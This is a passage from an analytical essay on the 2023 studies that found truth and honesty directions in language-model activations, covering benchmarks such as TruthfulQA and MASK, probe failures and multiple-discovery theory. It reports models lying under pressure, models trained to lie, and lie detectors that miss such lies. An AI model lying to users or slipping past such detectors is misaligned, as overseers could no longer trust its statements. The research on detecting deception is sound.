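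Classifiers trained on the benchmark seem to learn the style of true answers. Namjoo and colleagues tested them on 131 questions in which the false answers had the style typical of true ones. A classifier based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% right. After training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, it got 45.0% right, which is much better but still below chance.

Li and colleagues derived their directions from answers with the same bias, so the directions may have worked partly by making the model deny and hedge more, which TruthfulQA rewards. The gains on other tests suggest that this wasn't the whole effect, but Li and colleagues did not control for it. The objection applies less to Zou and colleagues' steering vectors because the team did not derive them from the benchmark's labelled true and false answers.

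The benchmark also no longer shows the puzzling pattern of larger models scoring worse. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was probably close to human performance on the new version. Even models that haven't been trained as assistants now appear to improve with size. In September 2026 Namjoo and colleagues still called TruthfulQA the de facto benchmark for common falsehoods, but a high score is now weaker evidence that a model outputs the facts it has learned, because learning more facts can also raise the score.

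### Measuring honesty separately

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,500 examples designed to separate honesty from accuracy, each about a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a false figure. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model believes. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief about the fact.

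A model is accurate if its belief (*B*) matches the truth (*T*), and it lies if what it states under pressure (*S*) contradicts *B*. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model is asked whether the rate was above 5%, once neutrally and once in a press statement. If it says "no" both times, it is inaccurate but honest. If it says "yes" to the neutral question but "no" in the press statement, it is accurate but lies.

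Among the leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (27%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63%). Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute therefore tended to be more accurate but less honest, which a test that mixes accuracy with honesty could have hidden.

Ren and colleagues also tried the version of representation engineering that trains extra weights. It raised the honesty score by 6.6 points for Llama 2 7B and 13.1 points for Llama 2 13B. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for honest and truthful answers raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Zou and colleagues had found such prompting ineffective on TruthfulQA, so the advantage of steering over prompting depends on the test. MASK infers a model's beliefs from its answers when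 nothing pushes it to lie. This doesn't require reading activations, so MASK can be used on closed models.

### Removing the benchmark

Burns and colleagues cited TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, only to support the claim that models repeat misconceptions. Azaria and Mitchell, Marks and Tegmark, and Campbell and colleagues could have run their experiments unchanged without it. Zou and colleagues would have lost their most quotable result, but they also tested their reading vectors on four other question sets and studied many concepts besides honesty.

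Li and colleagues relied on TruthfulQA for their probe data, the questions they used to choose the intervention strength, the automatic judge and the scores to beat. They could have found directions using the material from their transfer tests, for which GPT-4 wrote false answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But they could not easily have replaced a set of questions that a model gets wrong for reasons other than ignorance, with an automatic way to score written answers. Without TruthfulQA, they would probably have reported gains of a few points on multiple-choice tests and attracted less attention.

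TruthfulQA is too old to fully explain why several teams found truth directions in 2023. Lin, Hilton and Evans had already used it in 2021 to test GPT-J, whose weights were open. A team could have looked for attention heads linked to truthfulness in that model almost two years before Li and colleagues did so in LLaMA.

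## What the studies shared and how independent the teams were

Only two of the six teams used TruthfulQA, so it can't be the common factor. The table compares the studies on other things they may have shared. It uses the first version of each paper where possible, because some teams later changed their models or added citations.

| Study | Model | Data for the probe or direction | Type of probe | Cites contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Training or funding named |
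|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, December 2022 | Six models from 2019–2021, including GPT-J | Ten standard language datasets | Linear, without labels | Introduces it | Unconfirmed |
| Azaria and Mitchell, April 2023 | OPT-6.7b | Their own sentences | Small neural network, with labels | No | None |
| Li and colleagues, June 2023 | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna | TruthfulQA | Linear, with labels, one for each attention head | Yes | Two grants from the US National Science Foundation |
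| Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | Mainly Llama 2 chat models | Question sets, instruction data, Azaria and Mitchell's sentences | Direction of greatest variation, with few or no labels | Yes | None |
| Marks and Tegmark, October 2023 | LLaMA-13B | Their own sentences | Linear, mostly with labels | Yes | None |
| Campbell and colleagues, November 2023 | Llama 2 70B chat | A selection of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences | Linear, with labels | Yes | The ARENA course; EleutherAI's computers |

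All six teams had open weights, and all six fitted a classifier or a direction to activations. These similarities are weak evidence of what caused the work, because the list includes only studies that read truth from activations, and any such study needs access to activations and a way to read them.

The conditions that vary between teams are more useful. Five of the six teams used linear methods. Four used LLaMA, Llama 2 or models derived from them. All six used a Meta model if we include the older ones, OPT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was one of the models that Burns and colleagues tested. Only one team mentions a training course, and only one names a grant.

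Two other features varied with the studies' dates. The first two teams only read activations, while all four later teams also changed them. All three studies from October and November reused Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. One would expect this pattern if the later teams had read the earlier papers. A common outside cause, such as the release of LLaMA, wouldn't produce it.

### Who cited whom

The six studies form fifteen pairs. In eleven pairs, the first version of the later paper cites the earlier one. The table gives the closest documented link for each pair.

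| Later study | Burns and colleagues | Azaria and Mitchell | Li and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | None | | | | |
| Li and colleagues | Citation | None | | | |
| Zou and colleagues | Citation; earlier joint papers | Citation; shared data | Citation | | |
| Marks and Tegmark | Citation | Citation; shared data | Citation; thanks in both directions | None | |
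| Campbell and colleagues | Citation | Citation; shared data | Citation | Shared authors | None |

Three of the four gaps involve papers that appeared within about two months of each other, so the later team may not have seen the earlier paper in time. The exception is Azaria and Mitchell's omission of CCS, which had been public for more than four months.

The later teams also described their work as a response to earlier studies. Li and colleagues presented theirs as an extension of CCS. Marks and Tegmark said they were trying to settle a controversy. They took the idea of negating sentences from Levinstein and Herrmann's critique, and they pointed out that Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Levinstein and Herrmann had tested whether probes transfer but had never intervened on the model. Campbell and colleagues took their distinction between truthfulness and honesty from Zou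 and colleagues, their sentences from Azaria and Mitchell, and part of their notation for attention heads from Li and colleagues.

A team that cites a paper may have found it only after getting its own result. This is hardly possible for Campbell and colleagues, who needed Azaria and Mitchell's sentences to run their experiment. It is more plausible for Zou and colleagues, whose general approach has other roots. They present it as the counterpart of a view in neuroscience that explains thinking by patterns across many neurons instead of by single neurons and their connections. They trace their steering method to a series of posts by Turner and colleagues. But they derived their honesty direction from Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, so at least that part of the work began after April.

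In the June paper, Li and colleagues found that the difference in means steered LLaMA better than the probe's own weights did. Two teams reported similar results in October. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a described situation is. Logistic regression was best at picking the better of two situations, but adding its direction to the activations hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference in means did best across three tests: classification, steering, and the loss of accuracy after the direction was removed. Marks and Tegmark reported much the same contrast for truth. The two October papers don't cite each other, so their agreement could pass for a coincidence, but both cite the June paper.

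### Three grades of independence

Two teams may have been unaware of each other's work, known of it through papers, or been in personal contact. Citations help distinguish the first two cases. Acknowledgements and author lists show some personal contact, but never all of it, because researchers also talk at conferences and on forums without recording it.

The clearest case of contact between separate teams involves the two that did most to establish steering with truth directions on the original LLaMA. In the June paper, Li and colleagues thank Samuel Marks for helpful discussions. Four months later, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark thank Oam Patel, one of the June paper's two joint first authors, for suggestions. Both papers also thank Max Nadeau and Ziming Liu. David Bau, whose group is at Marks's university, advised Marks and Tegmark on their intervention experiments. He had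 previously worked with four of the five people who wrote the June paper on a study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which they edited activations to change the model's internal representation of the board.

*Representation Engineering* and *Localizing Lying in Llama* are even more closely linked. Campbell, Ren and Guo, who wrote *Localizing Lying in Llama*, published in November, are all among the 21 authors listed on *Representation Engineering*, where they are marked as equal contributors. Another of the 21 is Alex Mallen of EleutherAI, the group that was extending CCS, and Campbell, Ren and Guo thank him for advice in their paper. In a count of independent discoveries, these two papers come from one group.

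That group also had an older link to CCS. Three of its 21 members, Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and Dawn Song, had written a 2021 study of machine ethics with Collin Burns and Jacob Steinhardt, who both worked on the CCS paper. Zou and colleagues cite that study, and Zou had also written a paper with Steinhardt. These collaborations don't prove that anyone working on CCS discussed truth directions with Zou's team. Steinhardt's influence on the November paper is easier to trace. He, Danny Halawi and Jean-Stanislas Denain had studied models that repeat errors after seeing wrongly labelled examples. They found that the model's handling of right and wrong answers diverges after a certain intermediate layer. Campbell and colleagues say that this inspired them to replace the wrong examples with an explicit instruction to lie.

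Azaria and Mitchell are the only team with no documented link to earlier researchers. They thanked nobody and named no funder in the first version of their paper, so the lack of any mentioned contacts isn't strong evidence that they had none. Mitchell worked at Carnegie Mellon University, as did Zou and two of his co-authors, but a shared employer doesn't show that they spoke. Better evidence of Azaria and Mitchell's independence is that nothing in their experiment's design came from the other studies. Li and colleagues show no sign of having known about Azaria and Mitchell's work either, though they certainly knew of CCS.

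It is harder to tell how independent Marks and Tegmark were from Zou and colleagues. Their papers don't cite each other, and their author lists and acknowledgements don't overlap. But Marks and Tegmark thank Peter Park for discussions, and Park had just written a survey of AI deception with Hendrycks, who is listed last of the 21 authors on the Zou paper. The two teams could have heard of each other's plans, but there is no evidence that they did.

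### Different quantities under similar names

Whether two teams made the same discovery also depends on what they measured. Azaria and Mitchell studied the truth of statements, as did Marks and Tegmark. Burns and colleagues mostly studied whether an answer to a question is correct, and so did Li and colleagues. Campbell and colleagues studied honesty under instruction, and Zou and colleagues studied both correct answers and honesty.

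Marks and Tegmark were unusually explicit about what they did not mean by truth, and they list examples in an appendix. One is a prompt that tells the model to answer a question incorrectly and continues with the claim that Paris is in Egypt. They call this false answer compliance. A month later Campbell and colleagues published a study of such behaviour.

A simple model shows why the distinction matters for directions. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 if the prompt asks for honesty and −1 if it asks for lies. Suppose that the activation is

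*h* = *m* + *t* **a** + *s* **b** + *ts* **c**,

where *m* is an average, **a** is the direction for truth, **b** is the direction for the instruction, and **c** depends on the two together. In a true-or-false quiz, **c** stands for the answer that the model is about to give, because *ts* is 1 whenever the instructed answer is "True". Different experiments then recover different mixtures of the three directions.

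| Comparison | Difference between the activations |
|---|---|
| True minus false statements, honest prompt | 2(**a** + **c**) |
| True minus false statements, lying prompt | 2(**a** − **c**) |
| Honest minus lying prompt, true statements only | 2(**b** + **c**) |

The first two rows reproduce what Campbell and colleagues saw. If **a** is much larger than **c** in the early and middle layers, the directions under the two prompts are nearly the same there. If **c** is larger in the late layers, where the model's reply is determined, the directions become opposite. The last row corresponds to the way Zou and colleagues found their honesty direction. It doesn't contain **a**, because every statement they used was true. Such a direction can distinguish honest from dishonest runs almost perfectly without being a truth direction. Real activations may not add up so neatly, but even in this simple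 case, two teams could each report a direction for honesty or truth although their vectors were perpendicular.

The teams also disagreed about how many truth directions there are. Li and colleagues fitted a probe to their best attention head, then fitted a second probe that had to be perpendicular to the first. The second probe still did better than chance, so they concluded that truth occupies a subspace (a set of several directions) instead of a single line. Marks and Tegmark argued for one truth direction accompanied by other features.

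### How simultaneous the findings were

A multiple discovery in the strict sense requires two teams to make the same finding at about the same time without drawing on each other's work. Burns's team and Azaria and Mitchell's team meet this standard for the broad finding that one can tell from a model's activations whether a text is true or correct. They published less than five months apart and shared no data, model or method. Azaria and Mitchell's team and Li's team probably qualify too, since their papers appeared within about two months of each other and both teams fitted classifiers to labelled text. This case is weaker because Li's team already had the broad finding from CCS, so only their route to it through labelled data was independent of Azaria and Mitchell's.

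No two of the six teams independently made the narrower finding, a truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier doesn't provide a direction, and every team that reported one after December 2022 cited Burns and colleagues. The CCS paper arguably did not establish a general truth direction either, so a later team might deserve the credit. The candidates would then be the June paper and the two from October, but both October teams cite the June paper.

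The two October papers were written in parallel and, as far as anyone can tell, independently. But both teams were following up on the same three earlier studies and had seen similar gaps in them. *The Geometry of Truth* and *Localizing Lying in Llama* were also written in parallel, on different questions.

The 2023 burst consists of two separate initial studies, from December 2022 and April 2023, and four later ones that built on one or both. The later studies followed quickly because the teams posted their papers online without waiting for peer review. Three other teams used the sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's paper before it appeared at a conference. If every team had waited for the conference proceedings, the same work would have taken years and looked like an ordinary research programme.

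### Why agreement between connected teams counts for less

If several strangers report the same result, each would have to be wrong for a separate reason. Connected teams can all be wrong for one reason. Suppose that any single study has a probability *q* of being misled by its materials, and that with probability *r* the studies share whatever flaw there is. The probability that all *n* of them are misled is then

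*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*ⁿ.

If each of three studies has a 20% chance of being flawed (*q* = 0.2) and they share nothing, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they share everything, it is 20%, the same as for one study. If these two cases are equally likely, it is 10.4%, so the two additional studies only about halve the chance of error. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even partial sharing can remove much of the benefit of repetition.

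The studies may share a flaw in the sentences they used. Azaria and Mitchell's false sentences contain mismatched names, and a probe may detect the mismatch instead of truth. Campbell and colleagues fitted their probes to a selection of the same sentences. Marks and Tegmark's plain sentences about cities are new but have the same weakness, which only their negated sentences could expose.

Shared models have a similar effect. A peculiarity of LLaMA, whether from its training data or its design, could appear in every study that used it. Shared advisers are a subtler problem, because their suggestions may lead two teams to use the same layer, control and way of scaling a vector, and neither team will then notice what another choice would have shown. Good advice can also prevent errors, and the acknowledgements contain no sign that these conversations did harm.

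A study prompted by earlier work can still provide independent evidence. *The Geometry of Truth* is among the least independent of the six as a discovery, since its team knew three of the earlier studies and had talked to one of the other teams. But its evidence is among the more independent, because the team wrote most of the sentences itself, used a model that none of the earlier teams had reported on, and tried to reproduce the known failures. A team that didn't know the earlier work would probably have used only plain sentences and reported high accuracy, which would have added little.

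Unconnected teams agree loosely on where the information is located. The best layer in Azaria and Mitchell's main test on OPT and the best attention head that Li and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B both came well before the last layer. Shared sentences, models or advisers cannot explain this agreement.

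## Whether the simultaneity was inevitable or partly chance

Azaria and Mitchell reached the broad finding separately from Burns and colleagues, and within five months of them. Sociologists call such a case a "multiple" and have argued for a century about whether multiples show that discoveries are inevitable.

### Theories of multiple discovery

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, argued that each invention adds to a society's existing stock, and that the size of the stock helps determine how often new inventions appear. The stock therefore grows like money at compound interest, although vested interests and the difficulty of spreading ideas can slow it. On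 this view, the truth studies appeared once the stock included open models, probes and software, and it mattered little who carried them out.

The Columbia sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He treated independent discovery by several people as the normal case and called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", in a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He thought others would have made most of these discoveries too if the first announcement had not forestalled them. One of his arguments was that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that they expect rivals close behind. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, considers this argument fairly plausible. Merton still left room for genius. He thought a great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones,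 so without that person the same discoveries would still be made, but by several people.

Merton was also more careful about inevitability than his reputation suggests. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two groups to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

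The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, gives luck a larger role. In 1978 he found that a simple chance model, the Poisson distribution, predicts almost all the variation in how many people shared each discovery on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. The model also implies that many possible discoveries are never made. He concluded that progress is largely indeterminate, and that luck undermines the theory of social inevitability as much as the theory of great geniuses. A year later he tested chance, genius and the spirit of the age against 579 multiple discoveries and the careers of 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age.

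Other critics doubt that the people on these lists found the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that the lists group different inventions under one general name. The conservation of energy is a standard example of simultaneous discovery. INSEAD Knowledge attributes its discovery to scientific advances, interest in engines and the German philosophy of nature, but the historian Thomas Kuhn, who studied its discoverers in 1959, stressed how much their statements differed. The economist Don Patinkin proposed crediting a discovery only to people who made it the central message of their work.

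Patinkin's test, which compares central messages, would treat the first two truth studies as different discoveries. The central message of the December 2022 paper was that a model's knowledge can be found without labels. Azaria and Mitchell's was that a classifier can detect false statements, and they used labels throughout. The two studies count as a multiple discovery only if the finding is described broadly enough to cover both. A broad description also makes the finding look more inevitable, because more kinds of work would have produced it.

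### The Poisson model

Suppose that *n* teams each have a small chance *p* of making a certain finding within some period, and that no team's success affects another's. The expected number of discoveries is *λ* = *np*, and the probability of exactly *k* discoveries is approximately

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

| Expected discoveries (*λ*) | None | Exactly one | Two or more | Two or more, if anyone succeeds |
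|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

The last column matters because historians see only the findings that someone made. If each possible finding is made once on average, 42% of the findings they see are multiples, even though 37% of possible findings are never made. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with many missed discoveries, as Simonton argued.

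If 30 teams each have a 10% chance of making the finding, three will make it on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Which team makes it, and when, still depends on luck, and any particular team will probably fail. If discoveries come at random at an average rate of three a year, the first takes four months on average. There is about a one in five chance that it comes within a month, and about the same chance that it takes more than six months.

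One can also estimate *λ* from the events of 2023. Two independent discoveries are compatible with any average from about 0.24 to 7.2 (a 95% confidence interval). The chance that nobody would have made the finding was 79% at the lower end of this range and below 0.1% at the upper end, so the count alone is almost no evidence of whether the finding was inevitable. Treating all six main studies as independent would give a range from 2.2 to 13, and the chance of no discovery would be at most 11%. Much of the impression that the finding was inevitable depends on this mistake. Even the count of two is a biased sample, since nobody would be asking about the timing if the studies had not clustered.

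The model's main assumption is that the teams do not affect one another and share no changing circumstances. Three things violate this assumption here.

- Teams read each other's papers. The four later teams built on earlier results, which produced more studies than independent work would have.
- A published result also deters people. A researcher who learns that someone else has done the experiment will often drop it, so some independent discoveries never happen.
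- A shared event can raise every team's chances at once, as the release of a good open model does.

The last of these has a larger effect than one might expect. Suppose there is an even chance that a company releases such a model, and that the expected number of discoveries is 3 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A Poisson model using the overall average of 1.5 gives a 22% chance of no discovery, 33% of exactly one and 44% of two or more. Accounting for the uncertain release changes these to 52%, 7% and 40%. Single discoveries become rare, and the chance of any discovery at all falls well below what the average suggests. A cluster of discoveries is thus evidence that something they shared made them likely, but that shared event may itself have happened by chance.

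### Recent counts

The largest recent study, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), favours Merton's conclusion but not his mathematics. Li, Lin and Wu looked for groups of influential papers that had each displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without the old one. They counted each group as one multiple discovery. They compared the results with Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, and 880 from a database of protein structures. In all four datasets, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson model allows.

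A long tail like this would appear if some problems attract many more researchers than others, and also if discoverers influence one another. Li, Lin and Wu accept that the discoveries are not independent, but still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable and that funding and collaboration affect only how and when they happen. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because Merton's and Simonton's collections contain only multiples and so cannot show what share of breakthroughs had a single discoverer. Li, Lin and Wu also count the DNA papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as a double discovery, which is a poor example of independence because Watson had seen one of the Franklin group's X-ray photographs before he and Crick finished their model.

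Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a serious fault in the measure that Li, Lin and Wu used to select papers. This measure, the disruption index, is

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ),

where *N*ᵢ counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ those that cite both, and *N*ₖ those that cite only the references. Suppose two teams publish the same discovery and 100 later papers cite both, and nothing earlier. Each paper scores 1, the maximum. If one of the two teams adds a citation to the other's paper, all 100 later papers move from *N*ᵢ to *N*ⱼ for the team that added it, and its score drops to −1.

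Kim and colleagues used the whole citation network to build an alternative to the disruption index. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous discoveries or to a single breakthrough spread over two papers. A study that selects papers by the disruption index will therefore tend to miss simultaneous discoveries whose papers cite each other. In most pairs of the main truth studies, one cites the other, so the index would be unreliable for them.

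None of this shows how common multiples are among ordinary findings. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews studies that tried to measure this and points out that lists such as Ogburn and Thomas's show only that multiples are possible. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had anticipated their current project. If people were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of protein structures is more reliable because teams in that field deposit their results confidentially before publication. It found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery.

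Clancy then estimates how long the world might wait for someone else to make the same discovery. If a finding has a 3% chance each year of being discovered independently, the probability that nobody does so in twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 10% per year, it is 12%. The higher rate is more realistic for ideas that look important in advance, because they attract more people. Proteins discovered more than once also received more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of redundancy but the details have little, and that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

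Azaria and Mitchell's study did not depend on the one by Burns and colleagues, so it could have replaced that study as a source of the broad finding about truth. This is one case, but it is direct evidence that more than one team could reach the finding, and most discoveries lack such evidence.

### The argument for inevitability

The argument that the finding was inevitable has three premises:

1. Capable language models had a stable property for researchers to find: their activations separate true statements from false ones.
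2. The means of finding it were cheap and widely held.
3. Many people had a reason to look.

If all three are true, somebody would probably have found the property within a few years, and several people might well have found it at once. The argument also depends on the discoverers recognising what they had and on others noticing. Merton points out that published discoveries have sometimes gone unnoticed until someone made them again. In 2023 it was a safe assumption, because people read new papers on language models within days.

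The argument depends most on its first premise. Independent agreement is usually good evidence for that premise, but Merton noted that scientists have occasionally made the same error independently. Research from 2025 and 2026 tests the premise better.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

If training creates truth directions for a general reason, the 2023 findings did not depend on some peculiarity of LLaMA. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that has just read that the moon landing was a hoax can then predict the text better if it raises the probability of "and that the Earth is flat".

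They tested the idea on an artificial language. Each training text names a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability *ρ* both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of text it is reading will predict the second attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the saving approaches

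*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits.

Knowing whether a text is correct saves a language model at most 1 bit in predicting it if half the texts are correct, and at most 0.08 bits if 99% are. Training favours even small savings, so it can lead a model to represent truth without any truth labels.

The theory also explains how a one-layer model can do this. The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and in effect subtracts the one it has just read. The two cancel if they match, but otherwise leave a remainder that points in a different direction for every false pair, so no single direction separates true from false yet. The model then normalises the activation, dividing it by its length.

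For example, suppose the leftover is (0, 0) for a true pair and (1, −1) for a false one, and that a third number, unrelated to the facts, is always 1. The true activation then has length 1 and the false one has length √3. Dividing each activation by its length makes the third number 1 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one. Any false pair with a leftover of the same length, in any direction, also gets 0.58, so a threshold on the third number now separates the two groups.

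When 99% of the training texts were correct (*ρ* = 0.99), the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the linear separation appeared abruptly at around 7,500. The separation also appeared when 99.9% of the texts were correct, but not when all of them were. Small models trained on English sentences about real facts also memorised the facts first and developed the linear separation later.

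Ravfogel and colleagues also tested one prediction on LLaMA3-8B, an ordinary language model. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct final word about 4.5 times less probable. In the middle and late layers, a linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. Steering along the difference in means tended to make the correct word more probable again.

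The theory makes premise 1 more plausible, but Ravfogel and colleagues call their mechanism one route to a truth direction and probably not the only one. They trained on one type of fact at a time, so their result does not explain why a single direction works for cities, elements and translations. They also define truth in their artificial language as the attribute that appears most often in the training text, so a popular misconception would count as true.

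Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also indirect. It comes from news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article can correctly report that something did not happen, so this is not quite evidence that false claims occur together.

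### What the probes detect

Testing many models is a more direct way to check stability. Cooney and colleagues tried lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, and the detectors worked to some degree on instructed lies. The 2023 teams are therefore very unlikely to have found something peculiar to one model family.

The detectors that use activations or word probabilities did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell, although the written reasoning of all 13 trained models confirmed that they represented what they were denying. A second language model that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected the trained models in a way that favoured this method. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. While repeating an earlier study of deception, they found an error in how its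 code set the detection threshold. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive answers caught from at least 96% to 73%.

A probe can also fail because truth coincides with some other property in its training sentences. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by constructing cases in which truth conflicts with a property the probe may be detecting instead. In one test, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe for truth should score the first higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's cities and translations had an AUROC of 0.07, so it almost always gave the higher score to the wrong answer. The other earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, except for one whose scores were reversed on several of the tests.

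However, von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe that did very well. They used the same cities and translations, and added sentences about chemical elements and questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 on the test with brackets and on two similar tests. It was 0.98 when the model played characters such as a flat-earther, and true and false answers followed the same description of the character. The perfect scores are unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove these confusions, but the characters are a harder test. The result on that test suggests that recent models do have a linear signal for truth, and that probes trained on plain sentences in the style of 2023 pick it up mixed with other signals. There may be more signals in the mixture, because on Gemma 4, another of the three models, one earlier probe scored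 almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 on the characters.

Another objection, from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, is that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, true or not. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" by much the same process that would give the right answer, "Honolulu".

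Cheang and colleagues tested this on 12,293 questions by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if blocking changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. On a LLaMA-3 model, existing detectors separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.48 to 0.69. When they trained the model to decline to answer, it learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors and 33% of those that led to associated ones.

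This objection applies to the 2023 studies even though Cheang and colleagues studied answers that the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell made false sentences by swapping in random values, which usually have no special association with the subject, just as Paris has none with Australia in "The city of Paris is in Australia." A detector of recalled associations would do very well on such sentences. But it should fail on negated sentences, where some later probes succeed, so it would not explain every result.

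In many models, activations separate simple, well-known facts from arbitrary falsehoods. Training gives a reason to expect this separation, and any team that looked for it in a good enough model would probably have found it. There is much less support for the claim that the separation is the model's own representation of truth. Several teams could have arrived at that interpretation together because their test sentences had the same weakness.

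### The means and the motives

The means of finding truth directions had been easy to obtain for some time, which is a problem for the argument that simultaneous discovery was inevitable. GPT-J came out in June 2021, eighteen months before the paper on contrast-consistent search. If independent discoveries had occurred at a rate of three a year after GPT-J's release, we would expect 4.5 before December 2022, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1%. At a rate of one every two years, the chance would have been 47%. So either the finding was far from inevitable in 2021 and 2022, or something raised the rate.

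The dates are weak evidence that the rate of discovery rose. If two discoveries had fallen at random in the 24 months from June 2021 to May 2023, the chance of both falling in the last six months would have been 1 in 16. This figure overstates the evidence because the six-month window was chosen after the dates were known.

A higher rate would need more people looking or better models to look at. Premise 3 is the hardest to check, because people who had a reason to look but never did left no papers. ChatGPT probably gave more people a reason to look. One of the two independent studies grew out of AI safety research and the other out of concern about confident errors, so the finding probably did not depend on a single community. But neither motive led to more than a handful of documented attempts.

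Better models could also have raised the rate by making more results worth publishing. Researchers might not publish a weak result from a probe on an old model, but might publish the stronger result that the same probe gives on LLaMA. Some of the apparent rise would then come from a larger share of attempts being published, rather than from more attempts.

### The case for chance

Several of the events that shaped this work in 2023 had nothing to do with truth directions and could easily have gone differently. Meta chose to announce LLaMA in February and to give the weights to researchers. It could have waited until summer, or offered access only through its own servers, which would have made probing impossible. A single unknown person leaked the weights a week later. Meta released Llama 2 in July on terms that it could have made stricter.

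Chance may also have played a part through the paper on contrast-consistent search, which the later teams drew on, and through the few advisers who connected some of these teams. If one of those advisers had been working on something else that year, at least one of the papers might have looked different.

This case is strong for the number and timing of the later studies but weak for the broad finding, because the first two teams needed neither Meta's release nor these advisers. Even if LLaMA had stayed closed, other open models could have replaced it within months. The shared-event example in the Poisson model overstates the role of chance because it assumes that no discovery could happen without the release.

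### Four questions in one

The two sides disagree partly because "Was it inevitable?" combines four questions: whether anyone would make the finding, when, who, and in what form.

Researchers studying language models in the 2020s would very likely have found, sooner or later, that activations carry information about whether simple statements are true. Models kept improving, the method was easy, and two teams with different motives succeeded within months of each other.

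The date was much less certain. The finding could have come in 2021 on GPT-J, or plausibly not until 2024 if fewer people had been interested. The later papers were concentrated in 2023 in large part because of Meta's release dates and how quickly teams read each other's work.

Almost anyone with a graphics processor and some programming skill could have found truth directions. Who did so was largely a matter of luck, although access to training, colleagues and model weights limited the number of likely candidates.

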